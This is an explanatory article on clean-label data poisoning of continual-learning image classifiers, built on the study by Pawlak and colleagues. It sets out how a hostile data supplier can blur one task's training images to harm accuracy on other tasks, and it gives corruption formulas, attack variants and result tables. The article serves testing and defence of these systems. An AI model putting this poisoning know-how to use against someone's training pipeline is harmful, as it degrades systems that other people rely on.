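# Data poisoning of continual learners with ordinary image corruptions

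## Continual learning, data poisoning and image corruptions

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. A classifier trained this way can lose accuracy on earlier tasks when someone degrades the data of a new one. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) trained a network on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network learned the classes in six batches, the first of 100 classes and the rest of 20 each. In some runs, they blurred the training images of the fourth batch and left every label correct. The finished network did worse than a cleanly trained one on the blurred classes, and also on the three batches before and the two after, whose images were all sharp.

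The effect does not always appear. On a smaller dataset, with a different training method, the same blur did not harm the other tasks. Where the effect does appear, the attacker has needed very little access. In the setup Pawlak and colleagues call single-task poisoning, a developer keeps training a model on data from several providers, one of them hostile. That provider controls the images of a single task and cannot see the model or anyone else's data. Pawlak and colleagues later published the study in the proceedings of the 4th Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents, which appeared in 2026.

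### Learning tasks in sequence

Ordinary training mixes examples of every class, so each change to the network's weights is a compromise among all of them. Continual learning researchers call this joint training and use it as a comparison, usually as an upper bound. It requires keeping all the data. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual reasons why that may be impossible: a robot has limited storage, privacy law may forbid a hospital from keeping patients' images, and retraining a large model from scratch for every update is expensive. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) gives the example of a cancer detection system that must learn new types of cancer as researchers describe them.

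The learner receives a sequence of pairs $(C^1, D^1), (C^2, D^2), \dots, (C^n, D^n)$, where $C^t$ is the set of classes in task $t$ and $D^t$ is the training data for those classes. No class belongs to two tasks. While training on task $t$, the learner has only $D^t$, which it may go through many times. After each task, the tester measures accuracy on held-out images from all classes seen so far.

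Without countermeasures, training on tasks in sequence causes catastrophic forgetting, a steep loss of accuracy on earlier tasks. Masana and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks and trained a network on them in sequence. Average accuracy was 80.7 per cent after the first task and 7.9 per cent after the tenth. Some of that fall occurred because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten, not because of forgetting. For the same reason, the fair way to measure an attack is to compare the poisoned run with a clean run of the same sequence at the same point, not with the network's own earlier accuracy.

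Masana and colleagues distinguish four causes of forgetting. Weight drift occurs when training on new tasks changes weights that the old tasks depend on. This also changes the network's internal responses and outputs, which is called activation drift. Inter-task confusion occurs because the network never trains on classes from different tasks together, so it has no training signal to learn features that separate, say, a bus in the first task from a lorry in the fourth. Task-recency bias is a bias in the outputs towards the newest classes, which arises because the latest training session contained only those classes.

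Stability is how well a model keeps its accuracy on earlier tasks, and plasticity is how well it can still learn new ones. A network with frozen weights has perfect stability and no plasticity, while plain sequential training is close to the opposite. Continual learning methods are largely different ways of trading one off against the other. In the Tiny ImageNet runs, the blurred batch reduced both stability and plasticity.

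### Task-, domain- and class-incremental settings

The difficulty of a task sequence depends on what the model has to infer at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with MNIST handwritten digits, split into five tasks of two digits each. The accuracies below are the paper's averages over all five tasks and twenty repetitions.

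| Setting | What the model must decide | Plain sequential training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given the task, which of its two digits is this? | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Without the task, is this the first or the second digit of its pair? | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Without the task, which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 97.9% |

The 19.9 per cent is about what a network would score if it got only the last pair of digits right. Class-incremental learning is also the most natural setting for many applications. *iCaRL* (2016), an early paper on it, compares it to a child learning about new animals at the zoo without forgetting the pet at home.

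Pawlak and colleagues ran their experiments in the class-incremental setting. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) defines domain-incremental tasks as tasks with the same labels and different input distributions, and class-incremental tasks as tasks with disjoint labels. Blurring the images in one task of a class-incremental sequence adds a change in input distribution to the change in labels.

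### Learning without Forgetting

The main experiments use two exemplar-free methods, meaning methods that store no images from earlier tasks. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, introduced the first, usually shortened to LwF. Before training on a new task, one runs each new image through the existing network and records the probabilities it assigns to the old classes. One then adds output units for the new classes and trains on the sum of two losses (plus ordinary weight decay):

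$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{new} + \lambda_o\,\mathcal{L}_{old}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{new} = -\,\mathbf{y}_n \cdot \log \hat{\mathbf{y}}_n, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{old} = -\sum_{i} y_o'^{(i)} \log \hat{y}_o'^{(i)}$$

The new-task loss is the usual cross-entropy between the correct label $\mathbf{y}_n$ and the network's prediction $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_n$. The second term is a distillation loss. It penalises the network when its current probabilities for the old classes, $\hat{y}_o$, depart from the recorded ones, $y_o$, which stay fixed throughout. The primes mark a softening step with a temperature $T$:

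$$y_o'^{(i)} = \frac{(y_o^{(i)})^{1/T}}{\sum_j (y_o^{(j)})^{1/T}}$$

Li and Hoiem used $T = 2$. If the old network gave a new image probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 over three old classes, the softened targets would be about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the smaller probabilities count for more. The weight $\lambda_o$ balances old tasks against new ones. Li and Hoiem mostly set it to 1, whereas Pawlak and colleagues used 10, which favours stability.

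LwF does not use images from old tasks. Its only information about those tasks is the old network's responses to the new images, and Li and Hoiem warned that new images may be a poor sample of the old domain. Masana and colleagues cite findings that the distillation loss works well when successive tasks have similar images and much less well when they differ strongly. An attacker who blurs a task's images deliberately creates such a difference, and the targets recorded for that task are then the old network's responses to blurred images.

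### Elastic Weight Consolidation

The second method acts on the weights directly. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from the observation that a large network usually has many weight settings that perform equally well on a task. There is therefore likely to be a good solution for a new task B close to the one already found for task A. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) looks for it by minimising

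$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the loss on task B, $a_i$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of task A, $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts against the new one, and $F_i$ is an estimate of how much that weight mattered. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with a stiffer spring for a more important weight.

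The stiffness comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to a small change in each weight:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_i} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)\right)^2\right]$$

EWC has a Bayesian justification. The data of task A imply a probability distribution over the weights, which can stand in for the data when task B begins. The exact distribution is intractable, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the old values $a_i$, with precisions $F_i$ and no interaction between weights. Sources differ on which labels $y$ enter the average that defines $F_i$. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) takes them from the data, while *Continual Learning* (2020) draws them from the network's own predictions. The two methods can give different values of $F_i$, so anyone reproducing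 an EWC result should check which one the code uses. In both cases, the inputs are the images of the task just finished, whether clean or corrupted.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed why the weighting matters using a series of MNIST tasks, each with its own fixed pixel shuffle applied to every image. With plain training, the network quickly forgot the first task. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved much of its performance on the first task but left it too little freedom to learn the second. With Fisher weighting, the network learned the second task while retaining the first.

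Those tasks did not require the network to tell classes from different tasks apart. In the class-incremental version of split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias found that LwF and EWC both failed completely. Masana and colleagues found that LwF did better than EWC on CIFAR-100. EWC in particular has low clean accuracy in this setting, so an attack has less accuracy to reduce, and a small drop is weak evidence that EWC resists poisoning.

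### Replay from a stored buffer

The most common remedy for forgetting, according to Kluss and Bunzel, is replay. The developer keeps a small buffer of images from earlier tasks, known as exemplars, and mixes them into each new training session. Training on old and new classes together helps with both inter-task confusion and drift. In the ten-task CIFAR-100 experiment, a buffer of 2,000 images raised the final average accuracy of plain sequential training from 7.9 to 37.9 per cent. As tasks accumulate, a fixed-size buffer holds fewer images per class, and keeping that number constant requires more storage. Some methods avoid storing real images by training a second network to generate substitutes. Replay also affects security, because clean old images in the buffer make the training resemble joint training. Pawlak and colleagues found that, with replay, corrupting a single task harmed that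 task but barely affected the others, so their main result concerns systems without a replay buffer.

### What kind of poisoning this is

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to make the trained model perform worse or behave as the attacker wishes. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides it into three kinds. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the overall error rate on clean test data. A targeted attack aims to cause errors on particular test samples, and the model may work normally on everything else. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to some training samples and gives them a chosen label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, so the attacker can later obtain the label by adding the trigger to an input, for instance by putting a pair of sunglasses on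 a face.

Corrupting one task's images is an indiscriminate attack, because the attacker targets no particular test image and does nothing at test time. It is a crude one, since blurring photographs requires no knowledge of the data or the model. Many of the attacks in the survey need some knowledge of both, or a substitute for each, to search for the change to the training data that will maximise the victim's error after training.

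Pawlak and colleagues also describe their attack as clean-label. All authors agree that clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct. Cinà and colleagues add that the changes to the images are slight and imperceptible, because the attacker usually wants to get past a person who inspects the data. Pawlak and colleagues' attack is clean-label in the sense that a blurred frog is still labeled "frog", but strong blur is easy to see, so the attack might not get past such an inspection.

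### Corruption benchmarks

The blur itself comes from research with a different purpose. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted a standard way to find out how well an image classifier copes with bad pictures. They defined 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression), each at five levels of severity, and applied them to the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The result is ImageNet-C. They also supplied a version for the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. A tester takes a finished network $f$ and measures its average accuracy over the corruptions $c$:

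$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

Corruption robustness is a network's average performance under distortions that don't depend on the network, such as blur from an out-of-focus camera or darkness from a dim room. Adversarial robustness is its performance under the worst small distortion that someone could tailor to it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich stated that networks should not be trained on the ImageNet-C images, since the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen. Pawlak and colleagues instead use the same functions to corrupt the training images of one task, then test on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work that fine-tuned networks on blurred or noisy images to make them more robust, with mixed results. Training on one type of blur did not generalize to other types, and training on noisy images could leave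 a network underfitted.

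## Building a corrupted task to test a continual learner

### What the supplier controls

A tester should choose what to corrupt based on what an attacker could plausibly reach. In single-task poisoning, the attacker has access to the images of one task, but not to the model or the other tasks. Pawlak and colleagues also assume that the attacker, who supplies the images, does not know when the developer will use them. These limits rule out the attack in *BrainWash* (2025), for example, which needs the model's current parameters as well as the data of the latest task.

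In ordinary training, a single supplier can rarely spoil much of the dataset because it provides only a small part of it. When training is divided into tasks, one supplier can provide all the data for a task. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, 500 for each class, so a supplier of ten classes provides 5,000 images, a tenth of what joint training would use. If those ten classes form one task and the learner doesn't use replay, the network trains only on those 5,000 images until the task ends, with no clean images to dilute them.

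It is unclear how many real systems work this way. Pawlak and colleagues justify the setup by describing a data stream from several providers, but they name no deployed system. The setup would best fit a pipeline in which new classes arrive in batches, each from a single supplier, and the developer deletes the images afterwards. A hospital group that extends a cancer classifier to a newly described type might be an example if only one clinic had seen enough cases. The setup fits badly where the developer pools several suppliers' images of every class before training, because a supplier with a fifth of the images can then corrupt at most a fifth of each class. If the developer instead spreads one supplier's data over several tasks, that supplier could do more than the setup allows. Pawlak and colleagues acknowledge this but study the simpler case.

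### Five corruptions as operations on pixels

CIFAR-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark for small images, contains 19 corruptions, according to *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023). Pawlak and colleagues tried each one separately, but their results tables use only five: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Wherever those tables report a single corruption, it is Gaussian blur. Anyone repeating the work should select it by name, because the benchmark also includes defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur.

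In the formulas below, $x_{ij}$ is the value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $x'_{ij}$ is the corrupted value. The function clip replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel in every channel:

$$x'_{ij} = \text{clip}(x_{ij} + \sigma\,\varepsilon_{ij}), \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

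With $\sigma = 0.10$, the typical change is about 25 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, in which nearer pixels count for more. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$x'_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} G_\sigma(a,b)\, x_{i-a,\,j-b}, \qquad G_\sigma(a,b) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2} \exp\left(-\frac{a^2 + b^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

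Here $\sigma$ is a distance in pixels, and in practice software rescales the weights to add up to one. The original pixel has about 84 per cent of the weight when $\sigma = 0.4$, which hardly changes the image, and about 16 per cent when $\sigma = 1$.

Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards $\mu$, the mean of its channel in that image:

$$x'_{ij} = \text{clip}\big(\mu + c\,(x_{ij} - \mu)\big)$$

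If the mean is 0.5 and $c = 0.15$, a bright pixel at 0.9 moves to 0.56. Multiplying the differences from the mean by $1/c$ restores the original image, except for detail lost to rounding. An image that used all 256 brightness levels has about 38 left at $c = 0.15$.

Pixelation lays a coarser grid over an image of $n \times n$ pixels, with $m = \lfloor rn \rfloor$ cells on each side, and gives all pixels in a cell the same value:

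$$x'_{ij} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{(k,l) \in B} x_{kl}$$

where $B$ is the set of pixels in the cell that contains $(i,j)$. In code, this amounts to shrinking the image and enlarging it again. With $r = 0.65$, a CIFAR image goes down to 20 by 20 pixels and back up to 32 by 32.

JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. The encoder rewrites each block as 64 coefficients $F_{uv}$, which run from the block's overall brightness to its finest detail, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size $Q_{uv}$:

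$$F'_{uv} = Q_{uv} \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{F_{uv}}{Q_{uv}}\right)$$

The step sizes come from a standard table $T$, which the encoder scales according to a quality number $q$ between 1 and 100. The graphics library Skia and the research library TorchJPEG implement the same scaling factor:

$$S = \begin{cases} 5000/q & q < 50 \\ 200 - 2q & q \ge 50 \end{cases} \qquad Q_{uv} = \left\lfloor \frac{S\,T_{uv} + 50}{100} \right\rfloor$$

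Skia also keeps each step between 1 and 255. The first row of the brightness table starts at 16 and ends at 61. At quality 80 those two entries become steps of 6 and 24, and at quality 40 they become 20 and 76. Larger steps round more of the fine detail to zero.

### What severities 1 to 5 mean

The presets behind the five severity levels depend on the size of the image. The Python library YAMLE includes a version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's code, adapted to images of varying size, with these values:

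| Corruption | Parameter | 32 × 32 images (CIFAR), severity 1 to 5 | 64 × 64 images (Tiny ImageNet), severity 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | $\sigma$ | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18 |
| Gaussian blur | $\sigma$, in pixels | 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25, 1.5 |
| Contrast | $c$ | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Pixelation | $r$ | 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 |
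| JPEG compression | $q$ | 80, 65, 58, 50, 40 | 65, 58, 50, 40, 25 |

For noise and blur, a larger number means a stronger corruption, and for the other three a smaller one does.

The same severity level can mean different operations depending on the image size. A blur with $\sigma = 1$ is severity 5 on a CIFAR image, severity 3 on a Tiny ImageNet image and severity 1 in YAMLE's settings for anything larger. A tester who applies the presets for large photographs to CIFAR images will therefore start at the strongest blur in the small-image benchmark and go up from there. Verbal labels are no more reliable, as *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* calls the same blur moderate. The only dependable record is the parameter value together with the image size.

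Pawlak and colleagues do not state which corruption severity they used for their results tables, although they vary it from 1 to 5 in separate experiments. Anyone trying to reproduce a number from those tables could check their published code or run all five severities to see which one matches.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the benchmark paper, gives another reason to consider image size. It reports that results on 32 × 32 images do not predict how robust a network is on larger ones. This finding concerns networks that had finished training and were tested on corrupted images. Nobody has checked whether it holds for corrupted training images, but it is a reason to test at the resolution the system will actually use.

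The tester has to apply the corruption functions to the training images, because the ready-made dataset that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released in *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* contains only corrupted test images. It makes sense to corrupt the training images once, save the results, and then run the developer's usual cropping, flipping and normalisation on the saved files, because a supplier can only deliver finished images. Code that draws fresh noise each time it loads an image gives the network many noisy versions of each picture, which is closer to data augmentation than to a bad delivery.

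### Which classes and images to corrupt

Pawlak and colleagues describe an attack by three settings:

- $pcp$, the percentage of the task's classes that the attacker corrupts
- $pn$, the number of different corruptions in use
- $pp$, the percentage of images corrupted within each affected class

To build the task, one makes a fully corrupted copy $D_{poisoned}$ of the original data $D_{clean}$ and picks a set of image indices $I_n$ at random from the affected classes. The training set takes those images from the corrupted copy and all others from the original:

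$$D_p = D_{poisoned}[I_n] \cup D_{clean}[I \setminus I_n]$$

where $I$ is the set of all indices in the task. Labels stay as they were. If all classes are the same size and the task has $N$ images, the number of corrupted ones is

$$n = N \cdot \frac{pcp}{100} \cdot \frac{pp}{100}$$

Four combinations have names. The table's counts are for a ten-class task from CIFAR-100, before the developer sets aside any validation images. The last column shows how far the look of a training image alone narrows down its class.

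| Variant | $pcp$ | $pn$ | $pp$ | Corrupted images | Classes left after noticing the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | 100 | 1 | 100 | 5,000 | 10 |
| BAIT | 50 | 1 | 100 | 2,500 | 5 |
| MULTIBASE | 100 | 5 | 100 | 5,000 (1,000 per corruption) | 2 |
| MULTIBAIT | 50 | 5 | 100 | 2,500 (500 per corruption) | 1 if corrupted, 5 if clean |

BASE corrupts the whole task uniformly. BAIT corrupts half the classes and is named for the idea that the corruption is bait for the classifier. If five classes are blurred and five are sharp, blur is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data and fails on clean test data. The two MULTI variants divide the affected classes evenly among the corruptions, so each corruption covers two classes in MULTIBASE and one in MULTIBAIT. MULTIBASE therefore also links corruption to class, even though it leaves no class clean. Only BASE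 changes how the images look without adding information about their labels.

The number of classes in a task affects what these variants test. Pawlak and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tasks have two classes each, so BAIT blurs one class and leaves the other sharp, and a model can get every training label right from the blur alone. A BAIT result on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from a rather different test than one on CIFAR-100, even with identical settings. Two classes are also too few to divide among five corruptions, and the MULTI variants appear only in the experiments on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

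BAIT also doesn't require the supplier to control a whole task. Someone who provides only five of the ten classes can produce exactly the BAIT dataset by corrupting all five, provided the other five come from elsewhere uncorrupted.

Pawlak and colleagues report some results as the percentage of the whole training set that the attacker corrupted, which makes the attacks look smaller than they are. A ten-class task has 5,000 images, or 10 per cent of CIFAR-100, so BASE corrupts 10 per cent and BAIT, with 2,500 images, corrupts 5 per cent. Corrupting 80 per cent of the images in the five BAIT classes alters 400 of the 500 in each, or 2,000 in total. That is only 4 per cent of the training set but 40 per cent of the images in the poisoned task. At 4 per cent, the affected classes still contain some clean images, while at 5 per cent they contain none, and this difference matters a good deal for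 the damage.

### The task sequence

Pawlak and colleagues used three class-incremental sequences:

| Dataset | Tasks | Poisoned task | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 tasks of 2 classes | third | ResNet-32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 classes, then 5 tasks of 10 | fourth | ResNet-32 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100 classes, then 5 tasks of 20 | fourth | ResNet-18 |

The two networks are standard image classifiers with 32 and 18 layers. On CIFAR-10, Pawlak and colleagues trained for 200 passes through each task's data, starting every task at a learning rate of 0.05. They used FACIL, the software framework that Masana and colleagues published with their survey.

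Placing the poisoned task in the middle of the sequence lets one run measure the loss on both earlier and later tasks. However, the supplier does not know when the developer will use its data, so testing a single position covers only one possible case. Pawlak and colleagues tried all five positions on CIFAR-10. They consider the first task less of a concern because the developer has more control over the data and the starting model there than it does later.

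### Controls

The clean baseline run should use the same class order, training settings and random seed as the poisoned run. Comparing the two runs just after the poisoned task shows the immediate loss of performance on earlier tasks. A second comparison at the end of the sequence is needed to show any effect on later tasks.

The next control is joint training on the same images, with the same ones corrupted. Blurred training images will probably reduce accuracy on the blurred classes under any method. If accuracy on the other classes falls in both runs, the training sequence is not the cause. If it falls only in the sequential run, the damage comes from learning the corrupted data in isolation. If the system under test normally keeps a replay buffer, the tester should include it, because without it the test would measure a different system.

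Accuracy also varies from run to run for reasons unrelated to the attack. Pawlak and colleagues averaged five runs with different seeds, but their tables do not report the spread, so differences of about a point are hard to interpret. A new test should report the spread. It should also vary which classes BAIT corrupts, because Pawlak and colleagues found that the effect depends strongly on that choice. Training the clean, BASE and BAIT versions both sequentially and jointly, with five seeds each, already takes 30 runs for one dataset, one method and one severity.

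The tester needs a test set of clean images of all classes, including those in the poisoned task, from a source other than the supplier's delivery. Validation images split off from the delivery have the same corruption as the training images, so on a BAIT task the network would score well on them by recognising blur.

Pawlak and colleagues ran clean, joint and replay versions and tested on clean images, but they did not include a task whose images were poor by accident. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose their corruptions because these faults occur in ordinary pictures. Low light produces noise, and enlarging a low-resolution picture pixelates it. A supplier with a badly focused camera could unintentionally deliver something close to a BASE task. Two honest suppliers could together produce a BAIT task if each photographed half the classes, one with a good camera and the other with a bad one.

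An innocent task with the same pixels and labels as the poisoned one would add nothing to the test, because the network would react to both in the same way, whatever the supplier intended. A useful innocent task would use real photographs from a poor camera, or at least corruptions that vary in strength from image to image, as real faults do. The tester should then measure accuracy on both sharp images and images with the same fault. If the system will keep receiving pictures from that camera and the network has learnt to classify them, low accuracy on sharp images of those classes matters less. Loss of accuracy on the other tasks would still be damage. The innocent task also allows a fair test of any proposed detector, since a detector that has seen only sharp tasks and poisoned ones may have learnt only to flag blur.

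## Measuring the damage to earlier and later tasks

### The runs and the four accuracies

Pawlak and colleagues trained with LwF on all three task sequences. They also ran joint training and EWC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on Tiny ImageNet. In additional runs on the two CIFAR datasets, they used a third exemplar-free method, Learning without Memorizing (LwM). LwM keeps LwF's distillation loss and adds a penalty for changes in which parts of an image most influence the network's output. They used the same distillation weight as for LwF and a weight of 20 on the extra penalty. All the accuracies below come from the 2025 preprint and are worth checking against the 2026 proceedings version before being cited.

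To define the measures, let $a_{k,j}$ be the network's accuracy on clean test images from task $j$ after it has trained on tasks 1 to $k$. If task $p$ out of $n$ is the poisoned one, the four accuracies at the end of the sequence are

$$A_{poisoned} = a_{n,p}, \qquad A_{earlier} = \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{j<p} a_{n,j}, \qquad A_{later} = \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{j>p} a_{n,j}$$

$$A_{total} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{n,j}$$

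Pawlak and colleagues also report accuracy on the poisoned task and on earlier tasks immediately after training on the poisoned task. The damage is the difference between each accuracy and its value in a clean run.

The totals in their tables match the last formula to within rounding, so every task counts equally, however many classes it has. On CIFAR-100, the first task contains half of all the classes but gets a sixth of the weight. If an attack mainly harmed those 50 classes, the total would understate the increase in the share of test images misclassified. The tables give only the average over the first three tasks, so a reader cannot recalculate the total with classes weighted equally.

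Pawlak and colleagues use accuracy on later tasks to measure plasticity, but they measure it at the end of the sequence, when the network may already have forgotten part of the fourth CIFAR-10 task while training on the fifth. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the network learned a later task badly, or that it learned the task well and then forgot it. Someone running a new test can separate the two by saving the whole grid of values $a_{k,j}$. For a later task $j$, $a_{j,j}$ shows how well the network learned the task, and the fall from $a_{j,j}$ to $a_{n,j}$ shows how much it forgot afterwards.

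### Joint and continual training on CIFAR-10

The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with the change from the clean run in brackets. The third of the five tasks is poisoned.

| Method | Third task | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Clean | 93.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Joint | BASE | 0.1 (−93.5) | 94.1 (+0.7) | 93.1 (+0.7) | 74.9 (−18.2) |
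| Joint | BAIT | 46.2 (−47.4) | 93.8 (+0.4) | 92.7 (+0.3) | 83.8 (−9.3) |
| LwF | Clean | 50.2 | 62.3 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LwF | BASE | 39.9 (−10.3) | 59.1 (−3.2) | 65.4 (+1.5) | 57.8 (−2.7) |
| LwF | BAIT | 41.9 (−8.3) | 43.8 (−18.5) | 50.2 (−13.7) | 46.0 (−14.5) |
| LwM | Clean | 51.4 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| LwM | BASE | 40.0 (−11.4) | 58.2 (−4.4) | 64.5 (+1.7) | 57.1 (−3.3) |
| LwM | BAIT | 41.8 (−9.6) | 45.8 (−16.8) | 50.2 (−12.6) | 46.8 (−13.6) |
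| EWC | Clean | 20.0 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| EWC | BASE | 4.2 (−15.8) | 15.0 (+3.4) | 29.5 (+5.5) | 18.6 (+0.4) |
| EWC | BAIT | 16.7 (−3.3) | 3.7 (−7.9) | 24.9 (+0.9) | 14.8 (−3.4) |

In joint training, blurring both classes of the third task cut accuracy on them from 93.6 per cent to almost zero. This is probably because all the other classes had sharp training images, so blur alone identified the two poisoned classes and nothing in the training data linked a sharp picture to either of them. Under BAIT, accuracy on the task fell by about half, as would be expected if the blurred class dropped to near zero and the sharp class kept its accuracy. Neither attack reduced accuracy on the other eight classes below its level in the clean run.

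One entry for joint training looks wrong. The preprint reports 0.3 per cent accuracy on the third task under BAIT immediately after that task, almost the same as under BASE, although one of the task's two classes had only sharp images. The final figure of 46.2 per cent is much more plausible.

With LwF, the BAIT attack on the same images caused damage in different places. The total fell from 60.5 to 46.0 per cent. Since the five tasks count equally, the loss divides as follows:

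| Tasks | Weight in the total | Change in accuracy | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (third) | 1/5 | −8.3 | −1.7 |
| Earlier (first and second) | 2/5 | −18.5 | −7.4 |
| Later (fourth and fifth) | 2/5 | −13.7 | −5.5 |

Almost nine tenths of the loss is in tasks with clean images. The poisoned task lost less than either the earlier or the later tasks. In joint training, the whole loss is in the poisoned task, which lowers the total by 9.5 points, while small gains in the other tasks raise it by about 0.3.

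Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning does more harm in continual learning than in joint training. The CIFAR-10 results with BAIT strongly support this for the uncorrupted tasks, but whether it holds for total accuracy depends on the attack. Uniform blur lowered total accuracy by 18.2 points in joint training and only 2.7 with LwF, because LwF still classified about 40 per cent of the poisoned task's sharp test images correctly, while the jointly trained network classified almost none correctly. A tester who compared only totals could conclude that continual learning protects against uniform blur, so it is more useful to compare accuracy losses on the uncorrupted tasks.

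BASE had little effect on earlier and later tasks on CIFAR-10. With LwF, earlier tasks lost 3.2 points and later tasks gained 1.5. The evidence on this dataset that damage spreads to other tasks therefore comes from BAIT, where blur alone predicts every training label in the two-class task. LwM gave nearly the same results as LwF in every column, but it uses the same distillation loss, so this is only weak evidence that other kinds of method would behave the same way.

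### Larger tasks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the fourth of six tasks is poisoned, with three tasks before it and two after. The clean rows below give final accuracy in per cent, and the other rows give the change from clean accuracy in percentage points. Most of the CIFAR-100 figures for earlier tasks are calculated from the total and the other two columns, so they may differ from the published figures by up to 0.2.

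| Dataset and method | Fourth task | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, joint | Clean | 71.3 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| | BASE | −70.3 | +1.7 | +0.6 | −10.7 |
| | BAIT | −35.3 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −5.5 |
| | MULTIBASE | −67.0 | +1.5 | +0.2 | −10.4 |
| | MULTIBAIT | −31.6 | +1.1 | −0.1 | −4.8 |
| CIFAR-100, LwF | Clean | 61.7 | 30.6 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
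| | BASE | −16.2 | −13.3 | −1.1 | −9.7 |
| | BAIT | −17.4 | −7.1 | −7.4 | −8.9 |
| | MULTIBASE | −33.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 | −8.3 |
| | MULTIBAIT | −14.4 | −3.5 | −4.4 | −5.6 |
| CIFAR-100, EWC | Clean | 35.9 | 17.8 | 57.2 | 33.9 |
| | BASE | −10.3 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| | BAIT | −13.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −2.1 |
| | MULTIBASE | −22.8 | +0.2 | +1.7 | −3.1 |
| | MULTIBAIT | −10.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −2.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, LwF | Clean | 47.3 | 23.0 | 65.9 | 41.3 |
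| | BASE | −24.0 | −10.5 | −7.3 | −11.6 |
| | BAIT | −13.4 | −5.5 | −3.9 | −6.2 |
| | MULTIBASE | −6.0 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| | MULTIBAIT | −8.9 | −1.4 | −6.7 | −4.4 |

Joint training on CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern as on CIFAR-10. Only the poisoned classes lost accuracy under all four variants, and accuracy on the other tasks stayed the same or rose slightly. The tables include no joint run for Tiny ImageNet. It is reasonable to infer from the CIFAR results that training in sequence caused the damage there, but nobody has shown it directly.

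With LwF on CIFAR-100, uniform blur lowered accuracy on the earlier tasks by 13.3 points, more than two fifths of the clean network's accuracy on them, but barely affected the later tasks. Half-class blur lowered accuracy by about seven points on each group. On Tiny ImageNet, uniform blur lowered accuracy on both groups, including by 7.3 points on the later tasks. That loss on later tasks is the study's clearest case of a network learning new, clean tasks less well after a task in which every image had the same fault.

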